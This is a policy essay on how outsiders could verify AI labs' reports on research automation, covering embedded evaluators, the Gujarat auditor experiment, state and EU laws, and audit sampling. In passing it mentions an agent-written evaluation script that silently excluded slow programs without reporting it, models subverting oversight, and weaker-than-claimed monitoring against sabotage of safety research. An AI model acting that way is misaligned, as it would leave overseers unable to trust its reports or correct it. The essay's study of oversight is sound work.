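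A confession is easy to produce and gives a human auditor a place to start. It is probably most valuable when it reports a fault, because a model has little reason to invent one. A confession that reports no fault is weaker evidence. The model may have hidden a fault or failed to recognise it, and the judge that trained the model may tend to miss the same faults. If the agent that wrote the evaluation script treated the one-minute limit as a sensible way to save time, it would not have reported the limit as a fault.

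## Who could act as the independent third party?

An employer's wage statement gives a tax office evidence that the taxpayer could neither choose nor edit. A grader model can't provide that kind of evidence about a lab if the lab selects the transcripts to be graded and keeps the verdicts. The wage statement works because employers already know what they pay and can report it without the employee's permission. They also gain little from a false statement, since wages are usually deductible from their taxable profit and understating them would raise the employer's own tax.

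A witness is much less useful if it can't see the facts, has a reason to lie, or isn't free to report what it sees. An accountant who prepares a shopkeeper's tax return may see only the receipts the shopkeeper brings in. A business partner who shares the unreported takings knows about all the income but gains from hiding it. A bank in a country with strict secrecy laws sees the deposits and has no reason to lie, but isn't allowed to tell the tax office.

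### Suppliers, accountants and employees

Cloud companies and chip makers have billing records of how much computing power a lab has rented or bought. Those records don't show whether the chips trained a model, answered customers' questions or ran research agents. Suppliers also have more to lose by being candid than an employer does. A frontier lab may be one of a cloud company's biggest customers, and some cloud companies own stakes in labs: Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Google also trains models in its own data centres, where no outside cloud company can see its usage. Publishing a customer's usage would normally break a supplier's contract, so the supplier would need the lab's permission or a law that overrides the contract.

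The company that sells an AI agent may have a log of what the agent did. If the researcher with the evaluation script worked at a university, her agent's supplier could tell a journal which 450 lines the agent had written. The supplier would have little reason to lie about her in particular, and the journal could make her consent a condition of submission. This doesn't work for a frontier lab that does its research with its own models, because the lab is its own supplier. It might work for smaller developers that use a bigger lab's agents, though the supplier would then be reporting on a competitor.

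Financial auditors can check what a lab spent on chips, salaries and contractors. The lab chooses and pays them, which is a conflict of interest, but professional rules forbid them from owning shares in a client, and investors may sue them over a careless audit. They can also refuse to approve the accounts. But their expertise is in finance, so an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had paid for a cluster of chips, but not that Claude led 26% of the company's research.

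Employees see far more of the work than any of these outsiders. A programmer knows from her own work whether anyone read the agent's code before it went into an evaluation. But many lab employees own shares in the company and would lose money if a disclosure hurt it. Rewards for whistleblowers could offset that loss but might also attract weak accusations. An employee can report without permission only if the law protects her from her confidentiality agreement and from dismissal. Even then, she knows only about her own team, not how often other teams skip the same check. Whistleblowers are therefore better at exposing false statements than at supplying regular statistics.

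Government inspectors have no financial stake in the lab and, if a law gives them access, don't need its permission to report. But they don't see the research in their ordinary work, as an employer sees the wages it reports to the tax office. Like tax auditors, they have to ask for records that the lab created, and they need staff who can tell whether anything is missing.

### What an outsider can estimate

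Chan and colleagues at GovAI, an AI governance research group, proposed metrics that cover most of what these witnesses might report. The metrics include how a lab divides its computing power and spending, how many researchers it employs, how they use their time, and how often AI systems subvert human oversight. Outsiders can estimate some of the totals, but much less of the breakdown within them.

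| Subject | What an outsider can estimate, and how | What only the lab can see |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Total capacity, from chip sales, leases and electricity use | The share that research agents use |
| Spending | Total cost of chips and staff, from audited accounts | How much went to AI research, safety work or customers |
| Headcount | Number of technical staff, from job pages and professional profiles | How much of their time goes to reviewing agents' work |
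| Decisions | Almost nothing | Whether a person or an agent chose an experiment |
| Review | Almost nothing | Whether the reviewer read the work and could have found a fault |

Even a good estimate of a total may not help much in measuring automation. One proposed metric is the capital share of research spending, the part that pays for computing and other equipment instead of people. If a lab spends $900 million on computing for research and $300 million on researchers, its capital share is 75%. If the computing bill then doubles, the share rises to about 86%. Agents may have taken over more of the work, but the lab could equally have run larger experiments or paid more for its chips.

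If a third party can see a lab's total computing use but not what it was for, the lab can also correct its total while still misreporting the breakdown. Suppose a lab tells a regulator that it used 70 units of computing power, 40 for AI research and 30 for customers, and its cloud supplier then reports 100. The lab has to correct the total, but it can assign the missing 30 units to customers, even if they were used for research, and leave its research figure at 40. The regulator would then have an accurate total but might know nothing new about the research. Firms in Ecuador did much the same when they corrected their reported revenue and raised their reported costs to match.

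Outside figures can at least limit how large the false entry is. If the lab reported that the computing power used to serve customers had doubled while its audited revenue from them had not changed, the report would look suspicious. A lab might also claim that its staff had carefully reviewed all 40,000 changes that agents made in a week. If it had 1,000 technical employees who each spent ten hours a week on review, they would have had an average of 15 minutes per change. That may be enough if the changes were small corrections, but not if they were evaluation scripts. An outsider who knew only the headcount and the number of changes could challenge the claim, but someone would have to look inside the lab to settle it.

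### The terms for working inside a lab

Outside assessors used to examine finished models more than they examined the companies that built them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models to confirm safety claims or provide more evidence on them. OpenAI could also control what assessors published. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post.

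Three arrangements announced between September and November 2026 go further. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators should be able to watch models during training, follow decisions and talk to employees. Accenture, a large consulting firm, will do this through its AI business, Faculty. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in mid-November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

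| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access close to that of the company's own risk team | Testing models and safeguards, and assessing alignment | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | Anthropic pays directly | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Right to publish | Yes, without Anthropic's approval | More limited than METR's | Yes, independently |
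| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories | Details still open in September | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | Anthropic cannot veto publication | Details still open in September | OpenAI can request one |

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the most detailed account of METR's terms. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, desks and access to internal tools. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic encourages its staff to tell the six anything else they would tell a colleague working on alignment risks. Other METR staff, including those who deal with Anthropic on separate projects, must stay out of the six evaluators' work.

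Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels, and METR is the only one at the highest. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what information evaluators need and must approve anything they publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to remove certain kinds of information, but they may say publicly whether they thought the removal was justified. METR has similar publication rights and much broader access. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage is in a category it may remove, but METR can always state what access it received.

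These terms are much better than a veto, but a company that uses a redaction right may hide more than one that never uses its veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it reported that most of its best evidence was missing.

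The difference probably comes more from the evidence than from the terms. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later team saw much more of the company's private data, so there was far more to remove. METR also began the acceleration assessment in August, before the October announcement promised narrower redaction rights, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. Future reports under the new terms will be a better test. If a company cuts most of the evidence from those as well, the agreed redaction categories are too broad.

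METR has less to gain from a false report than Accenture does. METR's funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Those companies do give it large amounts of free model access, which it needs for its research as well as its evaluations. Accenture gets money from Anthropic, the lab it evaluates, and also has a business relationship with it to protect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

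Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole might meet this definition. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. If Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture as fees, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty is far smaller and might depend heavily on the contract. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither funds this work yet.

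Social ties can bias an evaluator, as money can. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no. He points out that METR has disclosed strong social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. A financial auditor who had lived with or dated someone they audited would usually have to step aside. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that journalists have asked similar questions about the whole field. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public counts in its favour, but readers can't know how it would have assessed a company where its staff had no friends.

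Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic invited METR in and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss the government examiners in its offices, to whom Anthropic compares METR's team. METR's right to publish without permission is less useful when Anthropic controls its access. When Anthropic dropped the planned check of its computing power, METR could report that the check had stopped but couldn't finish it.

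### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that might pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported a violation could expect the factory to hire somebody else next time. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe how this affected the reports, and how the regulator tried to fix them, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

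The two-year experiment involved 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors under the new system also earned more if their readings were accurate.

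Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but check measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully on plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest auditors.

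The plants' emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much emissions vary between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. This may be the more important result for AI disclosure, because accurate reports changed what the plants did, presumably by allowing the regulator to act against the worst of them. If nobody had acted on the readings, better measurements might not have reduced emissions.

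The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the regulator introduced most of them together. Random assignment without central payment might leave auditors dependent on the plants. If auditors were paid centrally but faced no repeat checks, they might be independent but lazy, since they would earn the same fee for guessing.

AI labs have adopted very little of this system. No outside body assigns evaluators to labs. Anthropic chose Accenture, and METR and the labs chose each other. METR is funded by donations rather than by the companies it assesses, which is the closest any of these arrangements comes to a central pool. Anthropic pays Accenture to examine it, which is much closer to the old system in Gujarat. Neither METR nor Accenture earns more for being accurate.

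Random assignment would be awkward with so few labs and evaluators, but a public body could rotate evaluators among labs so that no evaluator's next contract depended on the lab it had just examined. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to have a plan ready by December 15 for government help with embedded evaluation, covering who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent. A proposal that let the lab choose its evaluator would omit one of the main reforms in Gujarat, even if the government paid the evaluator.

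Repeat checks are the easiest feature to copy. Anthropic hopes to have several evaluators with access like METR's, each publishing its own analysis, and disagreements between them would be informative. But two teams writing long reports may examine different things, so repeating a small, well-defined measurement would be a closer equivalent. An outside team could randomly draw 200 of the roughly 15,000 tasks behind Anthropic's 26% and rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. If the team disagreed with Claude on 20, the disagreement rate across all the tasks would probably be between 6% and 14%. At half an hour per task, this would take one person about two and a half weeks.

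Smoke is easier to remeasure than automation, though. Two engineers with working instruments should get nearly the same reading from the same chimney, while two experts could disagree in good faith about whether an agent led a task. More than one outside rater would have to rate some of the same tasks to find out how much disagreement is normal. Even then, the ratings wouldn't reveal tasks that never entered the company's records.

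### Secrets, security and too few assessors

Labs object that outside reports may reveal trade secrets. Anthropic argues that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it prefers to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish reasoned conclusions. That approach is reasonable for a model's architecture, which has little bearing on whether disclosures are accurate. Competitors would learn little from the share of evaluation scripts that a person read. The objection is stronger for evidence about acceleration, because a detailed account of how agents sped up the research could help competitors do the same.

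This secrecy means readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. If they publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly team without anyone being able to tell. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She also thinks companies' current claims are too vague to verify or disprove, which suggests that evaluators often have to gather new evidence before they can audit anything.

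Secrecy can also hide facts unflattering to the company. According to 春夏冬, the private version of Anthropic's August risk report included real examples of worrying behaviour by its models and of how its monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence implied. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic had withheld them for competitive reasons, but the public version made the company look better than the full one did.

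A partial solution is to combine several companies' data. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies had no right to approve its findings on the industry as a whole. But combined figures hide outliers, and an outlier may be the lab that matters. Evaluators could also publish the sensitive details after a delay. Six months would make most research tricks less valuable to a rival, and the details would still be useful to historians of the field. But a regulator deciding whether to intervene couldn't wait that long and would need to see the details in confidence straight away.

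Security is also a concern, because an evaluator that works with several labs collects secrets worth stealing. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole an access key for public models and used it to consume a lot of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that staff had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

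Labs can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the evidence on their own machines, as Anthropic does when it gives METR's team company hardware. Evaluators can also limit what their colleagues know. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with only the researchers directly involved knowing about unreleased models, which they discuss by code name. Some risk remains, but six more people on company laptops add little to it at a lab that already trusts its large staff with the same systems. A leak through an evaluator would be worse in one respect, because it might expose several labs at once.

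The shortage of qualified people may be the most practical objection. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, warned in October that access alone is not enough. Reviewers need expertise in the systems they assess, and inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. An evaluator who tests a model without the software that turns it into an agent may also miss much of what it can do. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website. A team of six inside one lab would take more than a fifth of them, and teams that size at five labs would require 30 people, more than METR has.

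Repeating METR's 11-week acceleration assessment four times a year at five labs would take about a dozen people working full time, which is still a small number for an industry this rich. Money for them seems to be available, since METR's *Updates* reported in August that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Hiring is probably harder, because the labs want to employ the people who can do this work.

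Because experts are scarce, it would also help if they didn't have to check everything. An accountant can confirm what was spent on chips without understanding machine learning, and a cloud company can record computing use every hour of the year. Embedded evaluators could then focus on finding out who chose the experiments and whether anybody read the agents' code.

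## What do laws require, and what would a stronger rule contain?

Evaluators now work inside labs by agreement, and a lab that dislikes their findings can end the agreement. A law could make such checks compulsory. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that touch on the models a lab uses internally, but none of them requires a lab to report how much of its research is done by AI.

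### What labs must report about internal use

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from their own use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they make of that internal risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

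This duty covers only catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The definition doesn't include faster AI research. A lab that saw no way its research agents could lead to such an incident could legally leave them out of its summaries, so Anthropic disclosed its 26% figure voluntarily. Companies must also publish a report when they make a new model available to outsiders, but not for a model they use only to write their own code.

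SB 53 does not require anyone to check the summaries on internal use. The Office must review reports of critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, but the law gives it no power to inspect a lab's logs. A false summary would probably come to light only through an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers or violations if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who knew that nobody had read an agent's evaluation code might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

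The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company covered. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. They also exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. Anthropic's statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of its research would probably qualify for this exemption, because the company's central estimate was slightly less than double.

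New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law but somewhat stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Under the act's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), labs must report every three months unless a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees to another schedule. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. Labs also share the office's running costs. This is a little like the central pool that paid pollution auditors in Gujarat, but the act doesn't provide for any auditors.

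The EU's rules come closest to covering AI-run research. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from developing and using them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not say explicitly whether this includes internal use. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, defines "use" to include the developer's own use. Developers who sign it agree to tell the EU's AI Office how a model has contributed to the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", and how they plan to use other AI systems to develop it over the next six months. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

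The code requires only a description, with no figures or set level of detail, so a paragraph like the one Anthropic published about Opus 4.6 debugging its own tests might well be enough. The report is due by the time the developer puts the model on the market, which may be too late to learn about the model's part in research. Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A lab could do a lot of work on the next model in that time.

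The AI Act lets the European Commission check companies by demanding documents and evaluating their models, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving misleading answers to a request for information is itself an offence. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office can enforce the rules on new models from August 2026 and on older ones from August 2027.

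| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | Description of a model's use in building and testing models (voluntary code) |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Power to check it | None in the act | None in the act | Can demand records and evaluate models |
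| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duty to report AI's share of research | None | None | None |

More specific requirements are still proposals. Maheshwari and colleagues have drafted a single report format to satisfy all three regimes. They recommend that a lab write a report, and argue that the model is safe to use, whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would close the gap before release. New York may offer the quickest route to a compulsory figure, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, and could probably ask for data on AI research automation without a new law.

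### Reports that start from the logs

Labs shouldn't decide what counts as AI-led research, just as employers don't decide what counts as wages. A regulator would have to set rules for counting edited lines and throwaway scripts. For whole tasks, it could adopt Epoch AI's levels and publish rulings on borderline cases such as the 500-line evaluation script. Some of these choices would be arbitrary, but every lab would have to apply the same ones, and none could change them after seeing the result.

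Definitions will go out of date quickly. When a definition changes, labs could report under both the old and new versions for six months, so that readers can distinguish changes in the work from changes in how it is measured. SB 53 offers a useful precedent by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update terms such as "frontier model", and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a definition applies. A measure such as "AI contributed substantially" would fail that test.

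Once the definitions are fixed, the agents' logs could fill in most of the report. The draft would list which models worked on which tasks, how many changes they made and whether anyone opened the files before the code went into use. Staff could correct the draft, but the record would keep the original entry and the reason for the change. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe a "ghostwriter effect", in which people put an AI's contribution out of mind and so under-report it. Logs would avoid this problem, but they can't record the use of tools they don't cover, so the form should also ask about unlogged AI use, and a named person should sign the answer.

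A lab that keeps its own logs could still rewrite them. To guard against this, the lab could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which is a short code calculated from the file. The code changes if anyone alters a single character of the log, but it doesn't reveal the contents. An inspector who opened the log a year later could confirm that it hadn't been changed since the fingerprint was made, but not that it was complete at that time.

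The amount of detail in a disclosure should depend on the task. Based on their survey of computer scientists, Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest sorting research tasks into those where disclosure is mandatory, recommended or optional. Respondents also thought disclosure more necessary when AI did most of the work under loose supervision. A lab could combine the two ideas. Polishing a memo would need no entry, and a script that draws a chart would only be counted in a total. Code that decides whether a model passes a safety test would need a full entry with the name of the person who approved it.

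The survey isn't enough to set the categories for a lab, because its respondents were thinking of papers, their opinions varied widely, and they put code in the middle of the scale. The consequences of an error are a better basis for the categories than the type of task, since the same 20 lines of code could be trivial in a chart but determine the result of an evaluation.

### What to inspect

A regulator needs random audits to estimate how often a lab's entries are wrong, and targeted audits to look for the errors that would do the most harm. If a lab misdescribed 2% of 10,000 evaluation scripts, an inspector who read 200 at random would find about four of them and have a 98% chance of finding at least one. But if the lab had misdescribed only one script, and a decision to release a model depended on it, the same sample would have a 2% chance of including it. The inspector should also read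 every script behind a release decision and check any entry that looks implausible, such as a ten-minute review of 5,000 lines.

The EU code requires a developer to give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. If 5% of an evaluation's transcripts had a serious fault, five samples would include a faulty one only 23% of the time. Reaching 95% would take 59 samples, and the AI Office can ask for more than five. The developer also draws the samples, so it could quietly draw again if it disliked the first five. The AI Office could prevent this by choosing the transcript numbers itself.

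Inspectors also have to be able to recognise a false entry. Few Danish taxpayers changed their returns after receiving letters warning that they would certainly be audited, and frequent inspections would probably have little effect on a lab if the inspectors couldn't read its code.

### A discount for confessing

Inspectors won't see most entries, so labs need a reason to correct their own. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) shows that an offender who confesses should pay slightly less than the average cost of staying silent. If the fine for a false report is $5 million and the chance of detection is 20%, a lab that stays silent pays $1 million on average, so one that confesses should pay just under $1 million.

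This discount barely weakens deterrence, because a lab that misreports still expects to lose about $1 million whether or not it comes forward. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate those who come forward. Kaplow and Shavell also count it as a benefit that the offender pays a known sum instead of risking a much larger one.

If the penalty for confessing were the full $5 million, labs would stay silent. If it were $50,000, a lab could publish a false figure before an important release and cheaply correct it afterwards. The right penalty depends on how likely inspectors are to detect a false figure. If the chance were 2%, the penalty would have to be under $100,000, which would hardly deter a large lab, so leniency can't make up for weak audits. The offer would also have to expire once a lab learned that inspectors had chosen an entry. Otherwise, the lab would wait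 to see which entries they picked before confessing.

A discount would reduce the need to tell mistakes from lies, since a lab that corrected an entry promptly would pay the lower amount whatever its motive. The regulator could raise the charge if the lab kept correcting the same item, as Danish examiners do. However, Kaplow and Shavell's model assumes that offenders know what they have done. If an agent leaves a shortcut out of its summary, the lab has nothing to confess until someone checks, and it may prefer not to check. The regulator could therefore offer the discount only to labs that audit a fixed share of their own entries.

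The American laws include only parts of this. Both states let a lab amend an incident report when it learns more, but neither guarantees a lower penalty for doing so. In New York, a lab that files false information about its ownership or contacts pays $1,000 for each day the error goes uncorrected, so correcting it quickly saves money. A similar daily penalty could apply to false figures about AI research.

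### When almost everyone answers yes

Many disclosure forms ask only whether the author used AI. The answer becomes less informative as AI use spreads, and information theory gives a way to measure the loss. If a share p of all work involves AI and everyone answers truthfully, the average information in an answer, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no flag for AI use carries one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss, when half of all work involves AI. It carries about 0.47 bits when 90% does and 0.08 bits when 99% does. At 99%, someone who guessed "yes" for 1,000 projects without reading any forms would be wrong about ten times.

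A "no" would still interest a reader who wanted work done without AI, but it would become harder to believe as more projects used AI. Suppose 2% of the people who use AI deny it. If 500 out of 1,000 projects involve AI, there will be 500 honest denials and ten false ones. If 990 do, there will be ten honest denials and about 20 false ones, so about two-thirds of the denials will be false.

A scale holds up better. At Anthropic in August, about 10% of research was below AL3, 64% was at AL3 and 26% was at AL4. Knowing which of these three groups a task belonged to would provide about 1.25 bits, while a flag on the same work would provide at most 0.47. A level still leaves out which choices the AI made, though, and those are what a regulator or a colleague would want to examine. More specific questions would produce answers like these for the evaluation script:

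| Question | Answer | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the AI decide? | To drop programs that ran for more than a minute | The agent's log |
| What did a person decide? | What counts as a successful repair | The log and the file's history |
| Who checked the AI's decisions, and how? | The researcher skimmed the code, and nobody checked the time limit | Her review comments and any tests she ran |
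| What depended on the result? | The model's score in the system card | The system card |

A lab couldn't answer these questions for everything its agents do, since Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in a month. The form would have to be limited to choices that could change a result the lab publishes or relies on, such as which data to exclude or which failed run to ignore. An AI system would probably have to pick these out of the logs, and it might overlook the same choices the agent that did the work failed to mention, so some of the random audits should start from the raw log instead of the finished form.

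The answer about who checked the work is the easiest to inflate, because a reviewer can leave a file open for an hour without reading it. Labs could test human reviewers with planted faults, just as they can test AI graders. Reporting that reviewers caught, for example, 70 out of 100 planted faults would give the regulator far more information than a promise of careful review.

### Holding people responsible for results

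Some people would stop asking how the work was done and hold someone responsible for the result. The Linux kernel has done this since it stopped requiring its AI tag. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are also public and carry the authors' names, so a bad paper can damage their reputations even if it is rejected.

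This approach avoids several problems with disclosure. Nobody has to define AI assistance or remember it months later, and authors lose nothing by being honest about it. The approach can also catch errors that a disclosure would miss. If someone had asked the researcher to explain on video why her evaluation of 200 programs had produced fewer than 200 results, she would have had to find out about the one-minute limit. An author could rehearse an explanation that a chatbot wrote, but would still have to learn something about the work.

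For papers and open-source code, responsibility for results may well be the better rule, because readers mostly want to know whether the work is correct and whether someone will fix it if it isn't. But a regulator tracking AI research automation would learn very little from that rule. Two labs could publish equally accurate system cards and have staff who can explain every test, yet do their research very differently. At one, 200 researchers choose the experiments and direct the agents closely. At the other, 20 people approve plans that agents propose. The regulator might not discover the difference until the second lab released a surprisingly capable model.

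Liability also works poorly for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. A regulator who wants to act before the damage occurs needs information about how the work is changing.

Defenders of the results-only approach could reply that process data might not help much either. Toner and colleagues warn that experts disagree about AI research automation partly because they start from different assumptions, so new data may not settle whether an extreme acceleration is coming. They still think better data would be valuable. It might at least help a regulator notice that an acceleration had begun, even if the regulator couldn't predict it.

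### Paperwork, monitoring and secrets

Detailed records would be expensive if people had to write them. At five minutes per change, a lab whose agents made 40,000 changes a week would need more than 80 full-time employees to describe them all. If software drafted the records, and staff spent ten seconds confirming each draft and five minutes on each of the 400 most consequential changes, the work would take fewer than four people. Staff might still confirm drafts without reading them, so the lab could have them confirm routine changes in batches and focus on the 400.

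A single report for California, New York and the EU would avoid some duplication. The rules should also avoid burdening small developers where possible. Both state laws place most of their duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, and the EU code lets smaller companies provide less detail.

Monitoring agents also means monitoring the people who use them. A log contains a researcher's instructions, her mistakes, the hours she worked and perhaps something personal she typed there by accident. If managers used it to judge her performance, she would have a reason to move work that might reflect badly on her to a private chatbot, making the log less complete. A rule could forbid labs from using these records in pay or promotion decisions and require them to replace names with job roles in anything that leaves the company. Inspectors would still need a way to identify the person who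 approved a safety test, so the records couldn't be fully anonymous.

Confidential reporting would protect the trade secrets in the logs but leave the public dependent on the regulator for information. California exempts the summaries on internal use from its public records law, and the annual report its Office of Emergency Services must publish covers only safety incidents. New York's office can report anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety, as long as it protects trade secrets, but its first report isn't due until 2028.

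Regulators could keep the individual entries confidential and publish a few summary figures for each lab, such as the share of research at each automation level, the share of consequential AI decisions that a person checked, and the error rate that auditors found. A rival might learn something about how the lab works from the first figure, but would learn almost nothing from the error rate, which readers could use to judge how far to trust the other two.
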